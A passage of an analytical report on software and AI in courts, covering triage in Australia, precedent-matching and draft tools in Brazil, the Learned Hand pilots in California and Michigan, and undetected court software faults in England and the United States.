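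Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable and more likely to flag the writing of non-native English speakers. It also proposes other causes, including household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025. The criticism of the detector doesn't affect the main finding, which comes from counting cases. Debt is a weak explanation for this pattern because people who fall behind on their bills usually become defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. The retreat from enforcement is a more plausible explanation for 2025, but the share had already risen to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024.

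The response also objects to calling these litigants a burden and points out that their recorded losses fell from 19% of resolved cases to 13%. But dismissals rose from about 60% to 63%, so losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%. These figures cover cases that ended within 180 days.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar increase in the share of federal civil filings by self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%. In two large categories of case, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints whose style suggested AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of the others. Nearly four in ten of the complaints flagged for AI style were therefore not dismissed, and many of those flagged came from people who appeared to be suing for the first time. If a court used such a flag to sort complaints into a light track, these complaints would go there too.

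All these figures concern federal courts, while the intake software in Florida, Texas and Georgia serves state and county courts. Shah and Levy expect a larger increase in those courts but have not measured it. Palm Beach County ran its pilot in 2018, before the surge, so the surge can't explain it. Staff shortages and growing electronic filing came first, and AI-written complaints have given courts a further reason to continue. Clement and Robinson ask whether AI is also causing the growth in contract cases, which include debt claims. One of their slides has the phrase "Garbage In/Garnishment Out?", a reference to the risk that careless claims will end in default judgments and deductions from wages.

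### Ranking families by risk in Australia

Australia's federal family courts use a system called Lighthouse to find parenting disputes in which someone may be in danger. When someone files or responds to a parenting application in one of 15 registries, the court emails them a link to a questionnaire called Family DOORS Triage, according to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Lighthouse overview*. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes and asks only yes-or-no questions about family violence, child abuse and neglect, mental health, and drugs and alcohol. Answering is voluntary, and the link expires after ten days.

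The court has not published the instrument that turns the answers into a risk classification, so outsiders can't tell which answers make a case high risk or how much each one counts. A counsellor reviews each high-risk case and may interview the party by telephone. A judicial registrar, a court officer with some of a judge's powers, then decides whether to place the case on the Evatt List, a specialist list for families in serious danger. Parties at medium or lower risk receive safety planning and referrals online, and the court considers their cases for other procedures, including dispute resolution outside court.

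Placement on the Evatt List can change what evidence the judge sees. In a case described in the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Lighthouse update* (2024), a parent completed the questionnaire with an interpreter and reported controlling behaviour and violence. The registrar appointed a lawyer for the six-year-old child, ordered a prioritised report on the child and required agencies to share information. The child welfare department's records revealed a risk that someone could be killed. The judge then made temporary orders to protect the child and that parent, and the case ended within 12 months of filing. The court chose this example, and nobody can know how the case would have gone on an ordinary list, but the steps by which sorting could have changed the result are unusually clear.

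The judge can't see the answers to the questionnaire, and neither side can use them as evidence. The other parent can't see them either, which encourages people to answer honestly. But the screening isn't completely separate from the judge's decision. A judge who hears a case on the Evatt List knows that the court considered the family high risk, and she reads reports that might not exist if the registrar had left the case on another list. The parties at least receive a formal order when their case joins the list, whereas a litigant whose filing gets the wrong intake code may never find out.

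By November 2024, more than 17,000 parties had completed the questionnaire, and 61% of them were initially classified as high risk. A classification that covers most parties can't by itself determine which cases go first, so much of the sorting happens in later reviews. Counsellors had carried out more than 12,000 file reviews, and registrars had placed over 3,000 cases on the Evatt List. Those 3,000 cases are between about 18% and 35% of screened cases, assuming one or two parties answered in each case.

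The reviews are better at correcting false alarms than at finding danger the questionnaire missed. A counsellor may discover that a high-risk case is less urgent than it looked, but a frightened parent who answers "no" to every question gives staff little reason to call. In 22% of eligible cases, neither side responded. Some of those families may have been in more danger than those that responded, especially if a violent partner could read the other parent's email.

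The court reports that its monitoring and an analysis by Professor Jennifer McIntosh show that the questionnaire accurately identifies people at high risk. McIntosh wrote the original version, so this is not an independent evaluation, and the court's update includes no error rates. She is leading a research project, with the court as a partner, that will examine whether early triage is effective and worth its cost. Until the results are published, the number of cases on the Evatt List is evidence of how much the court uses the system and cannot establish whether it makes families safer.

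The scheduling program proposed for Indian courts in 2025 would instead rank cases by a weight calculated from their labels and age. Lighthouse uses the parties' own accounts of what has happened to them, and a registrar makes the final choice. The Indian program would be cheaper to run because it needs no counsellors, but it could not detect violence that nobody had mentioned in the court papers. It would, however, still rank the case of a parent who never opened the court's email.

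## Tools that match a case to a precedent or propose a draft

Intake software sends a case to someone who still has to work out the answer. Software that matches a case to a precedent comes closer to deciding the case because it supplies the legal rule, and drafting software can supply the ruling itself.

Suppose Ms Rivera argues that her debt is too old to sue over, the debt buyer replies that a $40 payment two years ago restarted the clock, and her state has two relevant precedents. Under the first, a payment restarts the limitation period. Under the second, it doesn't if the lender took the money from the debtor's account without permission. If software matches her case to the first precedent, the judge sees a payment and a rule about payments, and has no obvious reason to ask whether Ms Rivera authorised the payment. If the software picks the second, that becomes the main question in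 the case.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) also treats such tools as riskier than ordinary administrative software. It rates recommending a binding precedent as a moderate risk, and finding similar cases whose rulings can serve as models as a high risk. But it rates software that spots out-of-time claims as low risk, which seems too low. If a program wrongly treated the claim against Ms Rivera as in time and nobody checked, she could lose her entire defence.

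### Matching appeals to themes in Brazil

Brazil had about 83.8 million active court cases in 2023. Ferrari and colleagues report that the average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 every working day. Many cases raise the same legal question, so Brazilian courts try to answer it once and apply the answer to the rest.

At the Supreme Court, this happens through "extraordinary appeals", which ask the court to rule on a constitutional question. The court considers who is right only if it first admits the appeal. One condition for admission is "general repercussion", which roughly means that the question must matter beyond the two parties. The court groups recurring questions into numbered themes. It has dealt with more than 1,400 of them, according to *Admissibilidade do Recurso Extraordinário no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Miranda, 2025), a master's dissertation by a former member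 of the court's staff.

Matching an appeal to a theme can end the appeal. The court's rules allow its President to reject an appeal if the court has already held that the theme lacks general repercussion, or if the appeal contradicts the court's dominant case law. A rejected appeal goes back to the court it came from without reaching the justice who would otherwise have handled it.

The court introduced VICTOR in 2019 to help recognise themes in appeals. The software converts scanned pages into text, then finds and reorders the main documents in the file. It indicates whether the appeal may involve one of 28 themes, or returns "inconclusive". Ferrari and colleagues stress that a civil servant makes the final choice in every case.

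The court wanted to save time sorting cases. *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) reports that the court received about 42,000 cases every six months and that staff needed 22,000 hours to sort them, or about 31 minutes per case. Researchers at the University of Brasília assembled 45,532 appeals with about 4.6 million pages. They used 70% of the appeals to train their models, 15% to adjust them and 15% to test them. Each theme had its own yes-or-no classifier, which assigned the theme if its score reached 0.5, so one appeal could receive several themes.

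They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the software's matches that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of a theme's appeals that the software finds. The best model scored 89.6 out of 100 on the full set of appeals, with common themes counting for more. Its scores for individual themes ranged from 69.3 to 99.5.

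Suppose 100 appeals belong to a theme, and the software assigns that theme to 100 appeals but is right about only 69 of them. Precision and recall are both 69%, so the F1 score is 69, close to the lowest in the test. The software has missed 31 appeals and wrongly matched another 31. F1 counts both kinds of mistake equally, but their consequences differ. If the software misses a theme, a civil servant has to find it, as before. If it assigns the wrong theme and the civil servant agrees, the court may refuse an appeal because of a precedent about something else. A court more worried about wrong refusals than missed themes could set the threshold above 0.5 and leave more appeals for staff to match.

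One experiment suggests that this checking is harder than it sounds. The court's experts expected the main documents, such as the appeal and the judgment under review, to reveal the theme, and the other pages to add little. When the researchers removed those other pages from the training material and from 1,486 test appeals, the weighted F1 score fell from 90.3 to 84.6, and the score for one theme fell from 86 to 34. The software evidently used clues from pages that the experts would have ignored. A civil servant who checks a suggestion by reading only the main documents may therefore not see why the software made it.

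These figures come from a research test of older methods and are now mainly of historical interest. They measure agreement with labels that staff had assigned, so a tool that repeats a staff mistake is scored as correct. The 28 themes were the most frequent at the time but make up only about 2% of the themes the court has since dealt with. The test also didn't measure whether the match affected the result of any appeal.

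### Forms that choose the draft

The Supreme Court also uses a simpler system, in which people do the classification and software finds the draft. Miranda describes how it handles challenges to a lower court's refusal to send an extraordinary appeal up to the Supreme Court:

1. Specialised staff check the appeal for a known theme or a procedural fault, such as late filing, and fill in a form.
2. The answers select one of the standard drafts that the President's advisers have stored in the system.
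3. The software groups similar cases and creates a task for the President's team, which reviews the draft.
4. The court publishes the decision, and the case returns to the lower court. If the team finds no obstacle, the case goes to one of the justices instead.

A wrong answer on the form therefore retrieves the wrong draft. If someone marks an appeal filed on time as late, the President's team receives a well-written refusal for lateness. The team can catch the error by checking the dates, but the draft itself shows no sign of it. Because the advisers approved the standard text in advance, it may look more reliable than a draft written by a tired colleague.

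The losing party can bring an internal appeal against the President's decision, which is more protection than a litigant gets when a clerk applies the wrong intake code. But under a 2020 regulation, the office that advised the President on whether to admit appeals also advised on these challenges. If a party believed the office had chosen the wrong draft, the same office would have helped prepare the ruling on that challenge.

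The project started from the finding that, in 99.4% of the challenges analysed, the justices had upheld the lower court's refusal. This is a good argument for standard drafts, since it makes little sense to write nearly the same refusal thousands of times. But it also makes the system's mistakes hard to detect, because software that proposed refusal every time would match the old results in 994 of every 1,000 cases. A high rate of agreement between drafts and decisions therefore wouldn't show whether the system handles the other six cases correctly, and those are the appellants a draft could harm.

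Comparing admission rates before and after the project wouldn't settle the matter either. Between 2018 and 2020, the court also reorganised the offices that screen appeals. In July 2020 it changed its rules to send nearly all of these challenges to the President first, and revised the President's power to reject appeals that contradict its case law. If fewer appeals were admitted afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason. Miranda worked on the project from 2018 to 2022 and acknowledges that this could bias his account.

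Supporters of the system value consistency as well as speed. They believe two people who ask the same constitutional question should get the same answer, whichever employee opens the file. Miranda quotes legal scholars who object that relying on precedents encourages courts to examine cases too briefly and to standardise decisions superficially. The two sides disagree mainly about how often cases that look alike differ in a way that matters. A form can record such a difference only if its designers included a question about it.

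### Shortlists and draft rulings

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, has a tool called Athos that groups appeals with similar text. Staff can use it to find recurring questions that the court might resolve with a single precedent. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the court used Athos in 40% of the new recurring questions it formally recognised in 2020 and 2021. This figure doesn't measure how often the tool's groupings were right.

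Athos can affect cases that nobody has looked at individually. If it groups 500 appeals and the court answers the question they appear to share, a person whose appeal raises a slightly different question may receive that answer too. This is much less likely if someone rereads each appeal before applying the precedent.

*GLARE* (2024), which studies the same court's appeals, concludes that software should suggest several themes instead of one, because small details can separate one theme from another. It treats the task as a search, in which the appeal is the query and the themes are the possible results. Each theme is about 36 words long. One of them concerns how to count a limitation period that runs after a suit has begun. The software gives a human expert a short list to choose from.

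Suppose software ranks the right theme first for 80 of 100 appeals and in the top five for 95. If it shows only its first choice, it is wrong for 20 appeals. If it shows all five, an attentive expert can correct 15 of those mistakes. In the other five appeals, every suggestion is wrong, and an expert who assumes the right theme must be on the list will pick the closest one. A "none of these" option would help. A list also prompts the expert to compare themes, whereas someone shown a single theme may simply accept it, although people in a hurry can still choose whichever comes first.

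Brazilian courts have since built tools that write text with generative AI. Ferrari and colleagues describe four:

| Tool | Court | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro State Court | Draft decisions and summaries, based on the case file and earlier rulings |
| ChatJT | Labour courts | Help with writing rulings that follow precedent |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Draft rulings and assessments of cases |
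| MARIA | Supreme Court | Draft summaries and headnotes for the justices' opinions |

MARIA, which the Supreme Court launched in December 2024, seems the least likely of the four to change a result. It drafts headnotes, which summarise opinions, so a justice who knows the case can check the draft against the opinion. A mistake the justice misses could still mislead later courts that read only the headnote. ASSIS and Logos are used earlier, when the judge may not yet have decided anything.

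China's Same Type Case Reference system uses software both to find and analyse similar cases and to draft judgments. If one system does both jobs, a poor match can also shape the draft. The draft will then fit the precedents it cites, so the judge may not realise that they are the wrong ones.

In March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts except the Supreme Court, issued rules on generative AI as part of a wider scheme that classifies court software by risk. A person must review AI-generated text before it goes into a decision or a draft opinion. Judges may use AI to help draft but may not ask it what to decide. Ferrari, a federal judge, served on the group that wrote the rules.

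This line is hard to apply to a tool that drafts a whole decision, because a draft ruling has to favour someone. If the judge tells the software to write a refusal and gives her reasons, she has made the decision herself. But if she gives it only the file, she is in effect asking it what to decide. A court could enforce the rule by requiring the judge to enter a result before the software produces any text.

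### Learned Hand in California

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot of Learned Hand, software named after an American judge. It can condense hundreds of pages of legal argument and draft a tentative ruling for a judge, using samples of that judge's writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. Half a dozen civil judges received access. The motions they handle include requests for summary judgment and for approval of class-action settlements.

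The court requires judges to "review and edit" a draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling. Officials also say AI-assisted orders will undergo an independent review before publication. The company says its program checks every sentence of a draft against the sources and links to them, so that judges can verify the text themselves. Like the Default Assistant's check for invented quotations, these checks help with false statements, but they give less protection against omissions, because a draft can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the losing party's best argument.

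Nathan Hochman, the county's District Attorney, accepts that AI could save time on repetitive work, but calls using it to generate rulings "problematic". He argues that if a judge reads a proposed result before forming her own view, it "greatly influences" that view. A Los Angeles judge who isn't part of the pilot made the same point anonymously. Even a judge who rejects the draft may use it as her reference point.

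The court's spokesman replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with research, analysis and drafting without replacing the judge's independent role. The reply is partly fair, because a badly reasoned memo from a person can mislead a judge too, and a court that trusts such memos needs some further reason to reject a machine's. But Hochman had already said that a clerk's draft has this effect, and the long use of such drafts doesn't show that the risk is small.

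Unlike the software, a research attorney can tell a judge which arguments she considered weak and why she left them out. The software may also repeat the same mistake for every judge who uses it. A draft that imitates a judge's style could be harder to question because it reads like something the judge has already thought through, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The comparison with research attorneys fails for another reason in Riverside County. CalMatters reports that the court has a $10,000 agreement to test Learned Hand, and that its civil and probate attorneys mainly use the software to draft the research memos that judges rely on. A judge there may take a memo for an attorney's own analysis when it is the software's analysis, edited by an attorney. If she assumes the attorney did the research, she has less reason to look for wrong suggestions that the attorney accepted.

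Parties may never learn that software was involved. Under California's court rules, judges should consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but they don't have to. The Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only if AI wrote a document entirely. Los Angeles judges must edit every draft, a rule meant to keep them involved, so the use of AI in an adopted ruling will almost never have to be disclosed. A litigant can argue against a tentative ruling at the hearing, but without disclosure she wouldn't know that she might need to check it for the kinds of mistakes AI makes. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the tests.

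Accounts of the Los Angeles pilot conflict. The Los Angeles Times describes judges who have started using the tool and must edit its drafts before adopting them. The court told CalMatters that it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, separately from live cases, and that it is months or even years from using such a tool. The contract, worth about $314,000, allows tests on live cases. If the court's statement is right, the tool could not have changed the result of any case before the statement was made.

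The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results. Shlomo Klapper, its founder and a former clerk at a federal appeals court, doesn't claim that the software is free of bias, but he argues that people can test a machine in a way they can't test a human. That advantage helps litigants only if someone outside the company can examine the tests.

Klapper also points to delay, saying that some of his own cases once waited almost a year until he could find five free hours to read the papers. For a plaintiff waiting for compensation, a slightly worse reading next month may be better than a careful one next year. A faster but worse reading is less attractive to someone whose liberty depends on the ruling. The Los Angeles contract would allow the court to extend the tool to criminal cases, including motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after conviction.

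The court could use the tool to screen petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. Prisoners can send these petitions directly to the court, and a petition with merit leads to the appointment of a lawyer, written arguments and hearings. A judge who attended a lunch presentation in March said two colleagues explained that the software could propose whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. The court's executive officer and Klapper deny any plan to do this, although the court confirmed that the contract permits it.

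A wrong draft at that stage could do more damage than one later in the case. Suppose a prisoner writes that a prosecutor called him "an animal" but doesn't explain why the word had a racial meaning at his trial. A lawyer could supply the history and the transcript. But if the software proposes denial because of that omission and the judge agrees, the prisoner never gets a lawyer. A public defender who specialises in these cases told CalMatters that AI can't recognise such meanings. Her professional opinion isn't based on a test, but an unpublished test doesn't refute it.

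### Permission to appeal in Michigan

The Michigan Supreme Court uses Learned Hand to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases, according to a court spokesman quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Learned Hand (2025) announced the contract in August 2025 and promised to help the court's staff "get every decision right" without replacing them.

The text the justices read first is unusually likely to influence their decisions on these applications. Under the Michigan Court Rules' *Part 7.300 · Supreme Court*, an application may go to the court for a decision once the reply brief is filed or the deadline for it has passed. The court generally decides without oral argument, so the applicant usually has no hearing at which to notice that a justice has misunderstood her case. If the court refuses permission to appeal, the lower court's ruling stands.

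The court may also explain a refusal in a single sentence. In November 2024, before it had the software, the Michigan Supreme Court (2024) rejected an application in a case involving General Motors because it was "not persuaded that the questions presented should be reviewed". A reader of that order can't tell which question the justices found weakest, or whether they understood all of them. An order in this form would look the same if a summary had left out the applicant's best point.

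Brief refusals are therefore nothing new, and the software might improve on them by finding arguments that hurried staff would miss. But nobody can tell from the orders whether it does. As with filings that pass a confidence threshold, the court never discovers which refusals were wrong. It could find some of them by having staff who haven't seen the software's work review a random sample of refused applications.

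### How many judges use such tools

Official pilots account for only part of judges' use of AI. Klapper says that courts in ten states use Learned Hand. CalMatters asked California's 58 superior courts for their AI policies, and 51 replied. About a dozen said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. The courts answered as institutions, so their replies don't show how many judges use the tools, how often, or whether judges open them before or after making up their minds.

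Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazilian judges began using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their own initiative, often with personal subscriptions, to summarise files, compare witnesses' statements and prepare questions. Courses on the subject filled up quickly. The article doesn't estimate how many judges do this, and a court that counts only the software it has bought will miss this use. A summary proposes no result, but if a judge reads only the summary of a 300-page file, it determines which facts the judge sees, much as VICTOR's match could determine which rule the judge applies.

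### Whether the drafts change rulings

The evidence from Brazil, California and Michigan shows that a suggested precedent or draft could change who wins, but not that one has. The possibility is clearest in Brazil, where an answer on a form selects a draft refusal that can end an appeal.

Testing a tool on decided motions, as the Los Angeles court says it does, is a sensible first step because it puts no litigant at risk. But if the court counts agreement with the original ruling as success, the software will score well for repeating the judge's mistakes. In the audit of default judgments, the same court had rejected none of the six requests with defects that should have barred judgment, so software that approved all six would have scored perfectly on them. Such a test also can't measure how a draft influences the judge, who had ruled before the draft existed.

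The court could measure how much drafts influence judges by producing one for every motion but showing it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half. Suppose judges rule as the draft proposes in 85% of motions when they don't see it and 92% when they do. Seeing the draft then changes about 7 rulings in every 100. Judges who don't see the draft depart from it in 15 of every 100 motions, so J, the probability that a judge gives up her own view to follow a conflicting draft, is 0.07 / 0.15, or about 0.47.

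A court would need roughly 320 motions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and six judges could plausibly handle that many. Comparing only how often the two halves granted motions could miss the effect, because drafts that turned some refusals into grants would cancel out drafts that turned grants into refusals. To find out whether the changes were improvements, the court would also need experienced lawyers to assess rulings from both halves without knowing which judges had seen a draft.

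## Cases in which court software errors went unnoticed

Most documented failures of court software involve ordinary programs rather than AI, such as databases that lose track of documents or forms that miscalculate totals. These failures are still useful evidence about automated sorting, because a judge misled by a hidden document or a wrong label decides the case without knowing that anything is missing. They also show how long an error can last when nobody is responsible for looking for it.

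### Hidden documents in English benefit appeals

HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts in England and Wales, introduced new case-management software in 2018. Judges, lawyers, court staff and the public use it to manage evidence and follow cases. Senior technical staff warned about lost and corrupted data from 2019, but the agency took several years to react, according to an internal report described in the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*. Users of the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, which hears appeals about benefits and child maintenance, were probably the worst affected.

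The software could hide documents when several people worked on the same file at once, according to HMCTS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The agency doesn't describe the fault in the code, but a common programming mistake has this effect. Suppose an appellant and a clerk both open a file that lists ten documents. The appellant adds a letter from her doctor and saves a list of 11. The clerk's screen still shows ten, so when the clerk adds a hearing notice, he saves a different list of 11. If the program keeps whichever list arrived last, the doctor's letter disappears from the file without an error message, although it may still be in storage.

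Accounts of the dates differ. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the justice minister Sarah Sackman said the agency discovered the problem in 2023 and finished fixing it in January 2025. The Law Gazette reports that the trouble began in 2020. The warnings of 2019 may have concerned other faults in the same software, which one BBC source said had a long history of data loss. Even by the minister's dates, the agency took at least a year to fix the problem completely after finding it.

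HMCTS staff initially rated the risk to proceedings as high and considered it "very likely" that the fault would affect the outcomes of cases, according to a March 2024 briefing for its chief executive. The check that followed covered only the latest three months of benefit appeals and identified 609 cases with possible problems. A team examined 109 of them, one of which had a "potentially significant impact". The briefing suggested that staff following normal procedure would notice anomalies and correct them by hand. HMCTS then reclassified the risk to all cases as low and decided against further checks.

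This left 500 flagged cases unexamined. If cases had been flagged at the same rate since 2020, there would have been about 12,000 by January 2025, and the team would have looked at fewer than one in 100. This is only a rough estimate, because the fault may not have been equally common throughout. It was also optimistic to expect staff to notice the fault. A clerk can see that a page is illegible, but a file without the doctor's letter looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that the appellant sent one.

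Managers decided not to tell judges or lawyers about the fault because they thought doing so would be "more likely to cause more harm than good". A vague warning could have led thousands of people to ask for new hearings when few had lost anything. But not telling judges removed one of the best chances of finding the missing documents, because a judge who knew about the fault could have asked each appellant what they had sent and compared the answer with what was on the screen. Alex Chalk, the minister in charge of the courts at the time, told the BBC that nobody had told him either.

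The matter stayed open only because an employee made a formal whistleblower complaint. Investigators led by a senior IT professional from the Prison Service interviewed 15 witnesses and examined incident logs and diary entries. Their report, which circulated inside the agency in November 2024, found "large scale" data breaches. It concluded that nobody knew whether the breaches had affected any results, because HMCTS had never investigated fully. The public learned of this in August 2025, after someone leaked the report to the BBC.

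### The dispute over whether it mattered

HMCTS responded that its own investigation had found "no evidence" of any effect on outcomes. According to the Law Gazette, the agency maintained that the fault had hidden only a small number of documents from users and that judges and parties could always get them in other ways. In a benefit appeal, for example, the department that made the original decision prepares the bundle, the set of papers for the hearing, and the appellant can add to it. HMCTS argued that anything missing from the bundle would come up at the hearing. The agency also considered the impact too low to report the fault to the data protection regulator.

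These safeguards protect the department's documents better than the appellant's. The department can reprint its own bundle, but it may have no copy of a medical letter that the appellant uploaded later. She can mention the letter at the hearing, but only if she attends and realises that the panel hasn't read it. An appellant who asked for a decision on the papers alone has no hearing at which to mention it.

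The agency checked 109 files, and one of them gave it cause for concern. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that it made no sense to claim there had been no impact after checking so few cases. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called for an urgent investigation and an audit of all the Ministry of Justice's computer systems. Its chair pointed out that the online probate service had also failed and had to be withdrawn for repairs.

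According to The Independent, Chalk said the fault could be compared to the Post Office scandal, in which hundreds of people who ran local post offices were wrongly convicted because the Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls. In both cases, managers were accused of knowing about a fault and not telling the people it could hurt. The harm is less comparable, because Horizon produced false evidence while the court software hid real evidence, and nobody has shown that the hidden evidence was decisive in nearly as many cases.

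Under pressure, HMCTS widened its check. Sackman's *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (2025), an answer to Parliament in October, reported that HMCTS was using new digital tools to analyse around 700,000 cases from the whole affected period. In the first phase, HMCTS reviewed a sample of 455 potentially affected cases. A judge confirmed that a document missing from one of them could have changed the outcome, and HMCTS offered the parties the chance to have the decision set aside and the case reheard. A month earlier, the minister had told Parliament that there was no evidence of any impact.

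The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* calculated that the same proportion of 700,000 cases would be about 1,500. This is probably far too high, because the 455 files were already suspected of having a problem, and most of the 700,000 may have had none.

Nick Goodwin, HMCTS's chief executive, wrote to the House of Commons Justice Committee about this work on 11 November 2025 (*Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service*), 1 December 2025 and 19 March 2026. The agency's annual report, published in July 2026, puts the share of affected cases at 0.002%. According to the report, HMCTS contacted the parties, offered them the chance of a new hearing, and has since added monitoring and alerts to catch any recurrence.

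The annual report doesn't give the number of cases or the total behind the percentage. If the total was 700,000, then 0.002% is 14 cases. That is hard to reconcile with 609 flagged cases in three months, unless nearly all of those were false alarms or the percentage counts only cases in which a hidden document could have changed the result. The offer of a rehearing to everyone involved suggests the second explanation. Either way, the agency can no longer maintain that judges always had the documents they needed.

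*HMCTS IT bug could have caused documents to go missing*, in Today's Family Lawyer, cites the agency's statement that the hidden documents had remained on the system. This made the later check possible, because software could search for them years afterwards. The BBC's sources also said that the court software had overwritten some evidence, which no later search could recover if no other copy survives.

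A separate fault in the family courts is harder to assess. The BBC's sources claimed that it made more than 4,000 documents disappear from hundreds of cases between families and public authorities, including child protection cases. The agency reportedly discovered the fault in 2023, possibly years after it began, and fixed it without investigating whether it had affected any results. The Ministry of Justice didn't answer when the BBC asked about emergency child protection cases. *Court service cover up*, a post on the family law blog Pink Tape, complained that no substantive answer had appeared elsewhere.

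Sackman gave a partial answer in September 2025. The minister said that local authorities usually send a full bundle directly to the court in these cases, which reduces the risk that a judge will miss a document, and that the ministry had found no effect on any decision so far. The bundle is a stronger safeguard than the one in benefit appeals because a lawyer assembles it outside the faulty system, but a parent's late evidence may not have reached it. The minister also said that the government had asked HMCTS to change its criteria for when to tell users about technical problems.

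### Errors that came to light sooner

HMCTS's annual report describes several smaller faults that lasted weeks rather than years. In November 2025, a defect in the immigration tribunal's software stopped it from processing applications for help with fees. The system treated some people who should have had their fees waived as if they had failed to pay, so up to 95 appeals may have ended before anyone considered their merits. HMCTS reinstated the affected appeals and improved its checks on new software before release.

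From September 2025, another fault added the full court fee to some judgments in the online money claims service, even though the court had granted a reduction or waiver. The agency corrected the software in October, then reviewed the affected judgments (less than 5% of the service's total) and paid refunds where necessary. In August and September, emails about 93 family cases in West London went to the wrong address at Cafcass, the body that advises family courts on children's welfare. This delayed some hearings, although nobody had made a wrong decision about the families.

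The report doesn't name the people who noticed these faults. The faults were probably easier to spot because each produced something that looked wrong to someone, such as a notice that an appeal had ended or a fee that should have been zero. Staff could also compare the fees with the court's records of fee applications. But if a medical letter is missing from the judge's screen, the appellant may receive only a refusal, which looks the same as one from a judge who has read the letter.

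### No central count of lost filings

Sackman confirmed in *County Courts* (April 2026) that the Ministry of Justice holds no central data on document-handling errors or lost filings in County Court civil cases. The minister said both terms were too broad for a reliable answer. She added that HMCTS was reducing administrative errors by moving processes online, and that the government was investing £50 million to digitise the County Court further.

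The objection about definitions is reasonable, because a single total of document-handling errors would count a misspelt name the same as a lost defence, making it a poor measure of harm. But the ministry could count narrower events, such as default judgments that a court set aside because it had received a defence and not processed it. Without a count from before and after digitisation, the government will struggle to show that the change reduced harmful errors.

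HMCTS tries to prevent that error. According to a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, staff give priority to defences that arrive on paper and return the claimant's request for judgment. One online service waits briefly so that staff can check for paper responses, and another lets the court set aside a judgment if the response and the request for judgment coincide. These precautions would help a defendant in Ms Rivera's position in England if her paper defence had not yet been processed, but they would help less if someone had recorded it as general correspondence.

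### A divorce form that left out debts

In the English courts, divorcing spouses who disagree about money each complete a Form E, which lists their property, income and debts. For a time, the calculator in the online version failed to subtract some debts from the total. If a husband entered £160,000 in assets and £40,000 in debts, for example, the form could show him as worth £160,000 instead of £120,000. A judge or lawyer who relied on that total might expect him to pay more than he could afford.

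Nicola Matheson-Durrant, who worked at a family law clinic in Ascot, noticed the mistake in December 2015. The faulty version had been online since April 2014, and an earlier faulty version was online from April 2011 to January 2012. Thousands of people used the form during those periods, and many had lawyers who had good reason to check the figures. People were evidently less inclined to add up the numbers themselves because the form printed a total.

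The justice minister Shailesh Vara told Parliament in January 2016 that court staff had inspected 36,527 files and found the faulty form in 3,638. Of these cases, 1,403 were still open, so staff could warn the judge and the parties before a final order. The other 2,235 had closed, and the ministry wrote to the people involved. Vara argued that the error would often have made no difference because couples complete the form early and later evidence replaces it. That is plausible, and it would make the number of faulty forms a poor estimate of the number of unfair settlements.

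The error was much easier to put right than in the benefit appeals. The courts had kept the completed forms, which showed the individual entries as well as the total, so anyone with the file could redo the sum. The ministry also knew when each version had been online, so staff could limit their search to a defined period. They still had to check ten files for every one that had the fault.

### Wrongful detention after American counties changed software

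Mistakes in criminal court records can put someone in jail within hours. In August 2016, the courts of Alameda County, California, switched to Odyssey, a case-management program made by Tyler Technologies, the company behind the filing robots in Texas. The county's public defender, Brendon Woods, soon asked the courts to intervene. He said police had arrested some of his office's clients on warrants that judges had already cancelled, and that others had stayed in jail after they should have been released.

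Shelby County, Tennessee, introduced the same program in November 2016, along with other changes to its criminal justice computers. People held in the county jail filed a federal class action, alleging that the new systems had caused them to be held too long. The defendants later settled for up to $4.9 million. The settlement doesn't establish what caused each detention. The cause could have been the program, its connection to the jail's computers, or the county's failure to give clerks enough time to learn the new screens and keep up with their work.

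In both counties, prisoners and their lawyers reported the errors within months. The errors were easier for them to notice than for the benefit appellants, because a person still in jail after a judge has ordered her release knows that something has gone wrong, and her lawyer can compare the order with the computer record. The order makes it possible to correct the record and release her, but she has already spent extra days in jail by then. It also helps only if police or jail staff check it instead of relying on the computer record.

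### A colour label for visa applications

From 2015, the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. This wasn't a court system, but the colour worked much like a court track. Officials still decided every application, but the colour influenced how closely they examined it. They spent more time on red applications and refused them more often. The colour depended partly on nationality, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it treated as higher risk.

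The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings cases about technology, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results. If officials refused many applicants from one country, those refusals could help keep the country on the list, which led to closer scrutiny and more refusals. The borders inspector had already warned that the colour could become the decision in practice.

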